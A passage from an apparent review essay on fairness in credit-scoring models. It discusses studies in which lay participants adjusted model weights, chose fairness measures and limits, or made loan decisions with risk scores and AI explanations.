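The total gap between citizens and foreigners is 1.3. If a foreigner with the average score gets a probability of 50%, a citizen with the average score gets 79%. Deleting nationality from the model reduces the gap to 1.0, and the citizen still gets 73%. Halving the weight on years with the bank reduces the gap by the same amount. A participant who never touches the nationality bar can therefore help foreigners a great deal, or harm them, without intending to.

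In the experiment, the two halves of the participants differed most clearly on credit risk level and type of loan. The half who improved the ratio gave credit risk an average weight of −0.81, while almost everyone in the other half gave it −1.0. The halves also differed on whether the applicant had a joint mortgage, but with 26 items to compare, one such result could easily arise by chance. Nakao and colleagues name years of business with the bank as a fourth item, although that difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

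These items may also predict repayment. Someone who narrows the gap by giving less weight to credit risk might approve more people who later default, and a dataset without repayment records can't show whether this happens.

People find such indirect effects hard to see even when the software displays the weights. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to judge applications for small loans with help from a deliberately biased model. The model used the applicant's gender for some participants and the applicant's university for others, and some of the universities were women's colleges. A chart of how much each item had contributed helped people recognise the bias when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. In both versions, people who saw the chart approved fewer women than people who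 did not.

Telling participants about the bias and about the link between universities and gender made them more likely to call the model unfair. When they also had the chart, their decisions became fairer too. A weight slider alone shows how much an item counts but not which groups it affects.

### Two experiments with repayment data

Taka, Nakao and colleagues, in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023, last revised 2024), ran two further experiments on public data from the lender Home Credit. The data record which clients had difficulty paying, so accuracy here has more to do with repayment. The model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. In such a model, a weight affects how much the training process uses an item, but doesn't determine whether the item raises or lowers the score.

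In the first experiment, 58 people without a background in AI spent 20 minutes examining 1,000 applications. All of them marked decisions as fair or unfair, and 49 also changed weights. Afterwards, the researchers reversed the decisions marked unfair, added these cases to the training data and retrained the model. They described participants as "flying blind" because participants never saw what their changes did.

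Pooling everyone's input changed little. The researchers tried using all the marks, only the unfairness marks, or marks and weights together. In all three versions, the approval-rate ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.77 for gender and from 0.46 to 0.47 for age. For marital status, it rose from 0.65 to between 0.66 and 0.68. All the ratios improved, but none reached 0.8. The largest gain was in equal opportunity for marital status, where the gap shrank from 0.23 to 0.19. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to between 65.0% and 66.1%. The researchers did not compare these results with those of a model retrained on randomly marked cases, which would have shown how much such figures change by chance.

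Individually, about a quarter of the participants worsened the ratio for gender, and most of them also worsened it for marital status and age. Participants' age, gender and ethnicity did not predict the effect of their changes, so a lender could not have used these traits to choose the people whose changes would help.

In the second experiment, 66 people saw the information that had been missing before: accuracy, the approval-rate ratio and the average odds difference. The model retrained after every change, and participants could undo their last change if they disliked the result. The researchers then again built one model from everyone's input. The table compares approval-rate ratios.

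| | Original model | Pooled unfairness marks | Pooled marks and weights | Average of single-person models, marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 | about 0.64 |

With weight changes included, the pooled model was less equal on all three characteristics, and its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.0%. Taka and colleagues describe the changes for gender as so slight that the results can still count as fair, with a ratio that stays above 0.8. This is true when only the marks are used, which gives a ratio of 0.83, but including the weight changes lowers the ratio to 0.78, so the model no longer passes the usual test on gender.

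The live figures could not have prevented this, because each participant saw only the effects of their own changes and nobody saw the pooled model. But even in the single-person models, the average ratios for gender and age fell while participants could see the figures. Participants did better on some other measures. For example, they reduced the average odds difference for age from 0.34 to 0.32.

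### Does pooling cancel mistakes?

The usual argument for pooling is that people err in different directions, so their errors cancel out. If 230 people set a weight independently, averaging shrinks the random part of their error to about a fifteenth of one person's, since the square root of 230 is about 15. Averaging does not reduce any error they share, however many people take part.

Voting can enlarge a shared bias. Suppose each judge approves 60% of group A's applicants and 40% of an equally creditworthy group B's, a gap of 20 percentage points, and the judges decide independently. Three judges deciding by majority vote approve 65% of group A and 35% of group B. Five judges approve 68% and 32%, a gap of 37 points.

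*Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in general. If enough judges are reliable, a majority vote quickly approaches the correct answers, including any gap between groups in those answers. If the judges in a small crowd share a bias, the vote accumulates it. The theory covers votes on individual cases, so it applies more directly to unfairness marks than to averaged weights.

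The loan experiments fit both possibilities. In Nakao and colleagues' data, pooling participants' changes gave a ratio of 0.814, although half the participants had made things worse on their own. The researchers also divided participants into high and low groups on six measures of national culture, and pooling the changes within each group raised the ratio to between 0.792 and 0.888. But each participant belongs to six of these twelve groups, so the twelve results are not independent.

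In Taka and colleagues' second experiment, the pooled model was less equal than the average single-person model. Shared preferences could explain this, since the pooled model received everyone's changes at once. The design may also have contributed. Participants all saw the applications in the same order, so many marked the same ones, and the training data contained repeated cases with conflicting labels. Two experiments with different models and pooling methods can't show which result is typical, but they do show that a lender cannot assume a pooled setting is safe and would have to test it like any other.

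Negotiation is an alternative to averaging. In *FairPlay* (Behzad, Singh and colleagues, 2025), four groups of five people took turns editing a diagram of which data may influence a hiring decision, and saw how each edit affected the others' priorities. The groups usually agreed to stop after about five rounds. This shows that people can settle on a common model, though their agreement can still be unfair to people outside the group.

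### What the participants meant by fair

A defender of public involvement can reply that these results rest on a measure the participants never chose, and there is good evidence for this. Before the second Taka experiment, 31 of the 66 participants said that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them, while 25 wanted to avoid disproportionately disadvantaging protected groups. The first view is closer to counterfactual fairness, and on that measure the pooled weights did almost no harm. The scores for gender and age stayed at 0.88 and 0.85, and the score for marital status improved from 0.92 to 0.94.

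The weight changes suggest the same thing. In the first Taka experiment, participants adjusted car ownership most often, cutting its weight by 63% on average. They also cut the weight of gender by 73%, and those who changed income made it count about four times as much. These participants seem to have wanted decisions to depend on ability to pay, a preference that can widen gaps between groups for the reason shown in the three-item example. In the second experiment, participants who changed the weight of property ownership more than doubled it on average, which would favour older applicants over younger ones if older applicants are more likely to own a home.

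When people can write their own rules, many of the rules concern how the model reaches its decisions. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) helped 18 people without AI training turn their ideas about a credit model into testable criteria. The participants produced 47 criteria, 18 of which concerned what data the model may use and how much weight each item may have. One participant required the model to consider credit history and savings, give credit history the most weight, and give gender and age none. A model could meet all of these conditions and still have an approval-rate ratio far below 0.8.

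However, if every fall in a fairness measure can count as a different idea of fairness, no result could show that people had made a mistake. Taka and colleagues suggest that participants who did not improve the figures for age may not have cared about age, but those participants may equally have cared about it and failed. To tell which, researchers would have to ask each participant for a goal in advance and score the changes against it. Doubling the weight on property would then count as a mistake for a participant who wanted young applicants treated equally.

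### Time, understanding and stakes

The experimental conditions may explain some of the failures. Twenty minutes is little time to learn an interface and judge a model with 26 or 49 items of data. In the second Taka experiment, participants called the interface complex or confusing in 21 responses, and complained of too much information or too little time in 17. More than half of the participants said they had relied partly on looking through applications and judging by intuition. The researchers recommend allowing at least an hour.

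More time may help people find a problem without helping them understand it. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a fairness dashboard for job recommendations on 35 personnel staff and 35 job seekers. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and those who spent longer on the task did better. But the median score on a test of how the dashboard worked was only 40% before they used it and 43% afterwards. Participants' confidence in their understanding matched their previous familiarity with such measures, not their test scores. The personnel staff did no better than the job seekers. If loan models are similar, a lender could ask the public where to look for unfairness, but should not assume that confident people can repair it.

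Some research on correcting models through explanations involves no human participants. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, a 2026 study of image recognition, used simulated users, so its results show what ideal corrections could achieve but not what people would do.

In all of the loan experiments, participants received a small fixed payment whatever they did to the model, and no lender used their settings. People might be less willing to discount credit risk if they had to cover the losses from defaults, and might examine refusals more closely if their own applications depended on the result. Randomised trials at working lenders come closer to these conditions, including one in which trade creditors (firms that let customers pay later) set sliders.

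## Studies in which the public chose fairness measures and limits

Researchers can ask people which fairness measure a model should satisfy and how large a gap is acceptable, instead of asking them to change the model's weights. Participants then have to understand the measures, which is harder than many of them realise.

### Understanding the measures

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) reports two early online surveys that tested how well non-experts understand rules for fair hiring. In the first, 147 people read a rule that required equal selection rates for men and women, and on average answered 6.2 of nine questions about it correctly. One question was whether the rule always allows a manager to make offers only to the most qualified applicants.

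In the second survey, 349 people each read one of four rules. The average score was 53%, excluding questions the researchers dropped because they did not fit with the others. Most of the original nine questions offered only two answers, so someone who guessed would have got nearly half of them right. People with a university degree scored 14 percentage points higher than people who had not finished high school.

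The hardest rule was a version of equal opportunity that requires employers to turn down the same share of qualified men and qualified women. Participants scored 11 points lower on it than on equal selection rates, and several could not see why an employer would turn down qualified people at all. The wording may explain part of the difficulty, since equal refusal rates among qualified people are equivalent to equal offer rates among them. A lender could ask about the share of good payers who get loans rather than the share who don't, though Saha and colleagues did not test that version.

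The typical person in the second survey agreed that they knew how to apply the rule, but this confidence was unrelated to their score. People who understood a rule better also liked it slightly less. The correlation was weak (−0.11, or about 1% of the variation), but in the first survey, too, people who disagreed with the rule scored higher (7.0) than those who agreed (5.5). Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a measure may notice its trade-offs. If so, a lender should not take a lack of objections as informed consent.

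Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked people about outcomes rather than definitions. They asked 200 Americans, and then another 1,800, how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the higher rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the two rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, a proportional division gives about $31,800 and $18,200.

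Participants generally rated the proportional division as fairest. The second group also saw each applicant's race. When the applicants' repayment rates were 70% and 40%, this group rated an equal split as fairer than giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, but only when that applicant was white. Saxena and colleagues interpret their results as support for affirmative action. But the survey is a poor guide to lending policy, because a proportional division gives $5,000 to someone with a 10% repayment rate, and that loan would probably harm both the lender and the borrower.

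### Which measures people preferred

In two later studies, overlapping teams of researchers explained the fairness measures in detail and let people choose among them. Both studies used a logistic regression model trained on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. The model was correct for 76% of the 200 applicants that participants could examine.

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 people with no background in AI. In a one-hour session, each person explored eight fairness measures through text, charts and individual applicants, ranked their top three and set limits. In a second session, the participants negotiated in teams.

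Luo and colleagues, in *I think this is fair*, recruited 30 people and spent nearly two hours with each. Participants selected which items of applicant data the model should be fair on, chose a measure for each item and set a limit. They could also invent their own measures. The researchers analysed the responses of 26 participants, who produced 128 pairs of an item and a measure.

| Measure | What it requires | First choices in *EARN Fairness* | Uses in *I think this is fair* |
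|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates | 0 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among good payers | 1 | 20 |
| Predictive equality | Equal approval rates among defaulters | 0 | 2 |
| Equalised odds | Both of the previous two | 1 | 10 |
| Outcome test | Approved applicants equally likely to repay | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal approval rates among people alike in some respect, such as job | 7 | 18 |
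| Counterfactual fairness | Same result if the item is changed | 6 | 31 |
| Consistency | Similar results for similar applicants | 5 | 18 |
| Participant's own measure | Varies | not offered | 28 |

The first choices add up to 20 because two people ranked two measures equally.

Nobody put demographic parity first in either study, although it underlies the 0.8 limit and is one of the measures experts use most. This supports the objection that participants in the weight-changing experiments were judged by a measure few of them would have chosen.

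Participants who preferred individual measures often said that group averages hide differences between people. Those who liked conditional statistical parity wanted to compare similar people, for example managers with other managers. One participant pointed out that comparing only people with the same employment can hide a disadvantage that comes from age, because age affects employment and credit history.

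Most of the 28 invented measures combined existing ones. For gender, some participants wanted both counterfactual fairness, so that gender would have no influence, and equal opportunity, so that women who would repay were not refused more often than men who would repay. Combining them is sensible because a model that doesn't use gender can pass the simple counterfactual test while still relying on income.

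At least one combination reflected a misunderstanding. One participant expected a model that met either counterfactual fairness or consistency to meet the other too, but a model that ignores gender can still approve one applicant and refuse a nearly identical one just below the cutoff. Based on what participants said as they worked, the researchers report that all of them understood the tasks. However, they did not give a scored test like the one by Saha and colleagues, and nine participants said the measures took considerable time and effort to understand.

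The samples also limit what these preferences show about the public. Of the 26 participants, 25 had a degree and 18 were between 20 and 30 years old. The researchers had excluded four of the original 30 people because those four thought fairness meant judging each applicant's ability to afford the loan, which none of the offered measures expresses. The results therefore describe people who already accepted that a lender should compare outcomes, although the excluded view was common in the weight-changing experiments.

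### How three teams agreed

For the second part of *EARN Fairness*, the researchers formed three teams of six, putting people with similar preferences on different teams. One person missed the session, leaving five in the third team. Each team had to agree unanimously on a measure, without help from the researchers.

Team 1 eliminated the least popular measures by majority vote, then split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. It decided to use the first to check the model and the second to re-examine a decision when an applicant complained.

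In Team 2, everyone defended their own ranking and nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed because its members would accept only a unanimous result. The team eventually put conditional statistical parity first and added counterfactual fairness and consistency for individuals.

A few members dominated Team 3's debate, with one leading each side. The team chose counterfactual fairness first, then conditional statistical parity for subgroups defined by at least age and gender.

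All three teams agreed by combining popular measures, but some members had to give up their first choice. Team 1, for example, dropped equal opportunity and consistency, although each was one member's favourite. The teams did not have to agree on a limit or say what the lender should do if it couldn't afford to satisfy everything. Team 1 came closest to a usable policy, because its two measures apply at different stages. A points system would have produced a clearer winner. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, conditional statistical parity gets 36 points, consistency 23 and counterfactual fairness 21.

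### Protecting more than the law does

Experts who test models on the German data usually check age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Participants in *I think this is fair* chose an average of six items each. Together they chose 19 of the 20 available, all except the amount of credit requested.

Twenty-one people supported protection based on gender, 21 on foreign-worker status and 20 on age. But 15 people also wanted protection for applicants with no registered telephone, 12 for those with dependents and 10 for those borrowing for a particular purpose.

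The most common reason, given by 16 people, was that an item had nothing to do with repaying a loan. One participant called the telephone item "nonsense". Others objected to judging people's choices, such as what they wanted to buy, or to penalising those who care for children or parents. Some worried about indirect discrimination, pointing out that how long someone has lived at an address can count against recent immigrants.

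These reasons mix facts with values. A lender can check whether having a telephone helps to predict repayment, and if it doesn't, the lender can drop the item without making predictions less accurate. But data can't settle whether a parent should be at a disadvantage because people with dependents default more often, if they do. The interface showed participants how much each item influenced the model, but a large influence could reflect either a real difference in risk or a bias in the data.

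### How strict the limits were

In *EARN Fairness*, participants set an average limit of 9.3% on differences between groups. This is close to the customary 10%, though the researchers describe it as relatively strict. Nine people chose a limit below 10%, five chose exactly 10% and four went higher. For subgroups, such as young women, the average limit was 13%, partly because some participants thought that a test with more characteristics should allow more leeway.

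The limits in *I think this is fair* were tighter. For the most common pairs of fairness measure and attribute, they averaged 6% for counterfactual fairness on age, 4.75% for counterfactual fairness on telephone, and 3.2% for equalised odds on foreign-worker status. Luo and colleagues contrast these figures with the 10% and 20% deviations that experts usually allow.

The percentages measure different things. A 6% limit on counterfactual fairness for age means that changing an applicant's age may change the result for at most 6 in 100 applicants. A model that ignores age meets even a limit of zero, giving up only the accuracy that age contributes. The experts' 20% refers to a ratio of 0.8, whereas most of the group measures here are differences. If a lender approves 20% of one group and 15% of another, the difference is 5 points but the ratio is 0.75. A 5-point limit on approval rates can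 therefore be looser than the 0.8 rule when few people get loans.

Very small limits are also unreliable in small groups. In one display from the study, the model approved 124 of 145 men (86%) and 46 of 55 women (84%), a gap of about 2 points. Among applicants who were unemployed or had been in their job for less than a year, it approved 17 of 23 men (74%) and 16 of 20 women (80%). That 6-point gap in favour of women would break a 5% limit on conditional statistical parity. If the model had refused one more of those 20 women, the gap would have been 1 point, within the limit.

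Chance can produce a gap even in the full group. If a model gave every man and woman the same 85% chance of approval, the approval rates of 145 men and 55 women would still differ by more than 5 percentage points over a third of the time. Someone who sets a 5% limit probably doesn't intend to fail a model for a chance difference, so a lender would need to specify how many applicants the test must cover.

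### What participants knew about the cost

Participants in *I think this is fair* answered "What is the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept?" This wording makes any number above zero sound like a concession. The researcher warned them that measures may conflict and invited them to reorder their choices, which 10 of the 26 did. But as the researchers describe them, the interfaces in the two studies did not show how many extra defaults or refusals of good payers a limit would cause.

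Only one participant in *EARN Fairness* mentioned that a fairer model might be less accurate. His limits were among the loosest, at 17% for groups and 32% for subgroups. This is only one case, but a larger survey also suggests that people accept more unfairness when avoiding it would reduce accuracy.

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 Americans about automated decisions in four settings. Participants who weighed fairness against accuracy chose among four systems, from one that strongly favoured a group but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was highly inaccurate. In the mortgage setting, 43% accepted strong bias and another 32% accepted moderate bias.

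Respondents to this survey could choose an unbiased system only by accepting a highly inaccurate one, so the result does not show that three quarters of the public would tolerate strong bias at a real lender. Real trade-offs can be much smaller. In the earlier example, a lender needed only 40 more loans to meet the 0.8 limit.

Similar people may therefore have set strict limits in some studies and tolerated bias in others because they were asked different questions. The studies also differ in their samples and in how they describe unfairness, so they can't isolate the effect of showing participants a trade-off. An experiment that showed a realistic number of extra defaults to a randomly chosen group of participants would isolate that effect.

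### Could a lender meet all the settings?

A lender that refused everyone would score perfectly on nearly all of these measures. Every group's approval rate would be zero, similar applicants would get the same result, and changing an applicant's gender would make no difference. Whether the limits are workable therefore depends on how accurate the model must remain, and participants were not asked to decide that.

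Even one person's choices of fairness measures can conflict when a model makes useful distinctions. Suppose a lender approves 90% of men who would repay but only 80% of women who would. It could close the gap with a lower cutoff for women, but a man whose score fell between the two cutoffs would be rejected when he would have been approved as a woman, which violates counterfactual fairness. To satisfy both measures, the lender would have to change how the model uses other data, which might reduce accuracy more. One participant wanted both measures for five different items.

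Combining all the participants' choices creates further conflicts. For telephone ownership, one participant wanted approved applicants in both groups to be equally likely to repay, within 5%, while two others in effect wanted equalised odds. Suppose 80% of telephone owners and 60% of other applicants are good payers, and the lender approves 90% of good payers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. The lender meets equalised odds exactly, but about 95% of approved owners repay, compared with 87% of other approved applicants, and this 8-point gap exceeds the first participant's limit.

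The number of protected items is also a problem. For at least 13 of the 20 items, someone wanted counterfactual fairness, alone or in combination. To meet those demands with no tolerance, the model would have to ignore all 13, including job, property and the state of the applicant's checking account. Another participant wanted equal opportunity, within 20%, across credit histories and levels of savings, which would restrict some of the remaining items. The researchers did not train a model to meet these choices, so the loss of accuracy is unknown.

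Luo and colleagues suggest that a lender could adopt the most popular pairs with the most common limit for each, let people negotiate, or use software to search for a compromise among everyone's demands. They warn that popular choices may reflect society's biases and that negotiation is hard to organise for large groups. Participants' rankings could help by showing which demands to relax first.

### Who should choose

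The argument for letting the public choose is that training in machine learning qualifies someone to calculate a gap between groups, but gives them no special authority to decide how large a gap is tolerable or whether carers should pay more for credit. Someone at the lender makes these choices anyway, often by adopting a measure that is familiar and easy to calculate. Participants in these studies raised concerns that the usual tests on the German data would have missed, and most could explain their concerns.

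That argument supports giving weight to the public's reasons, but not using each person's numbers as settings. "Carers should not be penalised" is a clear instruction about values, whereas the effect of "conditional statistical parity on dependents within 3.5%" also depends on which applicants the lender compares, how many there are and what other limits apply. A person can sincerely hold the first and misunderstand the second. A lender would need to translate the preference into a setting, test it on its own applicants and ask people again once it knew the trade-offs.

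The law also restricts what a panel can authorise. One participant set a limit of 40% for gender under conditional statistical parity. A lender could meet that limit while approving 80% of men and 40% of women with the same type of job. The panel's agreement would be a poor defence against a claim of sex discrimination.

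## Experiments with lay participants deciding on loans with a risk score

Judgments about single loan applications are easier to check than the choice of a fairness limit, because researchers can compare them with what the borrower later did. The choice of a limit is partly a matter of values, so no repayment record can prove it wrong. In two large experiments, members of the public estimated the risk of default much better when they could see a model's score. In the first, they were still less accurate than the model alone. In the second, their better estimates did not lead to better lending decisions.

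### Estimating the risk of default

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 732 people in the US through an online work platform. Each person saw 40 loans from a set of 300 that Lending Club issued in 2015, 26% of which ended in default. Participants read seven facts about each loan, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate, and estimated the default risk in steps of 10 percentage points. The model used the same seven facts.

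The researchers scored each estimate with the formula

accuracy = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. An estimate of 30% scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if the borrower defaults. Participants earned $2, plus up to $2 more for accuracy.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six versions of the task. One version showed no score. The other five each presented the score differently: alone, already filled in as the answer, after the participant had made a first estimate, with a list of the facts that had raised or lowered it, or followed by the loan's actual outcome.

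| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No score | 0.757 |
| Score, then the actual outcome | 0.779 |
| Score alone | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then the score | 0.813 |
| Model without a person | 0.823 |

The explanation and the prefilled answer made no significant difference compared with the score alone.

These results are less impressive when compared with some simple strategies. Someone who answered 50% for every loan would score 0.75, almost as much as the people who had no risk score. Someone who always answered 30% would score about 0.81, slightly more than the people who saw the risk score alone. Much of the risk score's benefit may therefore have come from showing people that defaults were rarer than they thought. The version in which people made an estimate before seeing each loan's risk score supports this, because those initial estimates improved sharply after a single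 loan. A lender might achieve part of the same gain by telling reviewers the average default rate, though the experiment didn't test this.

Showing participants the actual outcomes made their estimates worse. A loan either defaults or doesn't, and many participants responded by moving their estimates towards 0% or 100%. After the first loan, they answered 0% almost three times as often. The scoring formula gives no points for a 0% estimate when the borrower defaults.

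### Awareness of errors and bias

A reviewer who knows when the model is likely to be wrong can correct it selectively. Green and Chen found little sign that participants could tell. At the end of the task, participants rated their own confidence and the model's accuracy. More confident participants were not more accurate in any version of the task, and they were less accurate in two. One of those two was the version where people estimated first, which had produced the best estimates overall. Participants' ratings of the model also did not match its performance on their 40 loans.

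The test was hard. All participants saw the same model, so its performance differed between them only because they drew different loans. Most never learned the outcomes, so they had no direct way to tell how well the model had done. But the group that did see outcomes was no better at rating the model.

Only participants who saw an explanation relied more on the model for loans where its score was closer to the outcome. In a parallel part of the experiment, 1,156 people estimated risks for criminal defendants awaiting trial, and those who saw an explanation relied more on the model when it was less accurate. The loan result is therefore weak evidence that explanations help people decide when to trust a score.

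The loan data did not include race, sex or age, so the researchers could test for bias only with the defendants. When the score was higher than the average estimate of people who hadn't seen it, participants moved their estimates about half of the way towards it for black defendants, but only 12% of the way for white defendants. Having participants make their own estimate before seeing the score reduced this gap by about four fifths. The same bias may not occur with loan applicants, but the result shows that people can treat groups unequally even when the scores are equally reliable for both.

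### Better estimates without better decisions

A lending decision can involve more than predicting default. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020, published 2021), Green and Chen asked 1,100 people about government loans for home improvements. Such a programme aims to limit defaults and to help low-income households that can't get affordable loans from banks, but a risk score contains information only about the risk of default.

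Green and Chen divide a loan decision into two steps, estimating the applicant's risk and then weighing that risk against the benefits of the loan. Governments usually assume that a risk score improves the first step and doesn't affect the second. Comparing decisions made with and without a score can't test this assumption, because a change in either step could change the decision. Asking people for both an estimate and a decision wouldn't work either, because the question about risk would draw their attention to risk.

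The researchers therefore randomly divided participants into four groups. About a quarter of participants estimated applicants' default risk, and the rest approved or rejected applications. For each task, about half saw the risk score, a percentage with no recommended decision. The researchers then used the average estimate for each applicant as a stand-in for how risky the people deciding on that applicant believed the loan to be.

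| | Without score | With score |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of default risk | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Accuracy of estimates (maximum 1) | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Applications rejected | 22.1% | 23.1% |
| Decisions that matched the borrower's later behaviour | 72.2% | 70.5% |

People who saw the risk score thought applicants were much safer, and their estimates were more accurate. They still did not reject fewer applicants. Their rejection rate was slightly higher, though the difference could be due to chance, and a slightly smaller share of their decisions matched what borrowers later did.

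To find out what had changed, Green and Chen fitted a logistic curve to the decisions. With the estimated default risk in percent, the chance of rejection is 1 / (1 + e^−s), where

s = −4.15 + 0.060 × risk, without the score

s = −3.41 + 0.065 × risk, with the score

For an applicant with an estimated risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 18.8% when participants saw the risk score and 8.7% when they did not.

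The formulas also show why the rejection rate stayed the same. Without the score, the average risk estimate is 38.5%, and a typical participant rejects about 14% of applicants at that estimate. If the score's only effect were to lower the estimate to 24.3%, rejections would drop to about 6%. But the score also changes how people weigh the risk, which brings rejections back to about 14%. The overall rates in the table are higher because participants and applicants vary widely around the typical case.

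Green and Chen summarise the effect as an 8.3% reduction in government aid, a figure that comes from a simulation and is in percentage points. Without the score, the rejection rate was 22.2%. It would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only participants' estimates of risk, but it was 23.2%, or 8.3 points higher, when the simulation included the change in how they weighed risk. Compared with having no score, the programme would make only about 1 point fewer loans, so most of the 8.3 points represents loans that applicants would have gained if only the estimates had changed.

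Another possible explanation for the unchanged rejection rate is that participants rejected the fifth of applicants who looked worst, with or without the score. They would then reject about as many applicants whatever risk other people estimated, and the score would not make them more cautious. The participants who made decisions never stated a risk themselves. The 38.5% came from other people, who had to put a number on a vague impression and may have chosen one that was too high. However, this explanation doesn't easily account for the slight drop in the accuracy of decisions, since a good score should help people pick out the worst fifth.

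Whether extra caution is harmful depends on the purpose of the loan. According to the fitted curves, a typical participant was equally likely to approve or reject an applicant at a default risk of 69% without the score and 52% with it. A commercial lender with a cutoff of 0.8 rejects anyone whose default risk is above 20%, so it would find both groups far too generous. A programme for low-income households may have good reason to accept more risk, and its managers would want to know that showing a score could make staff stricter.

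Asking the staff probably wouldn't reveal this effect. Participants who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, yet they rejected more applicants at each level of estimated risk. The effect may also differ in other settings. In a parallel part of the experiment on pretrial detention, the score made participants more lenient towards defendants they saw as low-risk and harsher towards those they saw as high-risk.

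### When a person and a model do better together

The estimates in the first experiment fit a wider pattern, in which people with a model's help do better than people alone but worse than the model. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in units of standard deviation, which puts results from different tasks on one scale.

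| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating text, images or other content | +0.19 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant. All these figures are averages, so they don't show what share of pairs beat the better partner. Results varied widely, and some pairs did much better than either partner. The +0.64 may be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing an improvement over people alone were more likely to be published.

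Adding a person tends to reduce accuracy in tasks that involve choosing between fixed options, and in tasks where the model does better than people. Loan decisions fit both descriptions, because a loan is either approved or rejected, and the model estimated risk better than people did in the first Green and Chen experiment.

Vaccaro and colleagues use three experiments with the same design to illustrate how people's skill at a task affects their results when working with an AI. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. For lending, this suggests giving reviewers the parts of a file they can judge better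 than the model, such as whether a document is genuine. Only three of the experiments in their review assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. The average result of those three was positive, but there were too few to rule out chance.

### Explanations and chat assistants

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on average, though many designers hope they will help reviewers recognise a model's mistakes. However, most of the systems the study covered predate today's language models. More recent loan experiments had similar results, with one partial exception.

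Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan applications each. Explanations of how much each item counted did not improve accuracy, but counterfactual explanations did. These describe a change that would have reversed the model's result, such as a smaller loan. Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand, but relied on the model more when it was right if they had them. That is useful, although lenders employ reviewers mainly for the cases where the model is wrong. Participants also followed the model more when its displayed confidence was high, which would be a problem if the model were overconfident.

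A chat assistant can answer a reviewer's questions, but it may also make bad advice more convincing. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju asked 306 people whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants decided alone, then saw the model's advice and could change their answer. Some explored explanations on a dashboard and others through a chat assistant. Both groups relied on the model too much, and an assistant powered by a large language model made this worse. The researchers suggest that exploring explanations led people to overestimate how well they understood the system. Deciding first, which had worked best for Green and Chen, did not prevent overreliance.

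Research on other tasks shows that explanations from language models can sometimes help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. The model alone got 60% right, people who saw only its answers got 48.5%, and people who also saw a language model's explanations got 72.5%. That last group still missed more than half of the model's mistakes. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), however, found that such explanations increased reliance without improving average accuracy. The type of task may explain some of the difference. Readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself, but they can't tell from a loan file whether the borrower will repay.

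Explanations can also make an unfair model look fair. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants who received the most explanatory information were the most likely to call a discriminatory model fair and the least likely to notice its unfairness. The study was not about loans, but Goyal and colleagues' participants had similar trouble noticing unfairness when a loan model's bias operated through the applicant's university. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that some language models consistently favoured older and male loan applicants, while human participants' biases were weaker and less consistent.

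People may need to learn from outcomes before explanations become useful. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies behind the Vaccaro results. The typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no information about outcomes. When people got explanations but did not learn the outcomes, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people got both explanations and outcomes, the pair did 0.30 standard deviations better, though this estimate is uncertain.

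None of those studies randomly varied whether people learned the outcomes, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Green and Chen did vary this and found that learning the outcomes made people's estimates worse, but they never combined outcomes with explanations. Lenders would also have to use old loan files for such training, because a new loan can take years to default.

### How far the results apply to lenders

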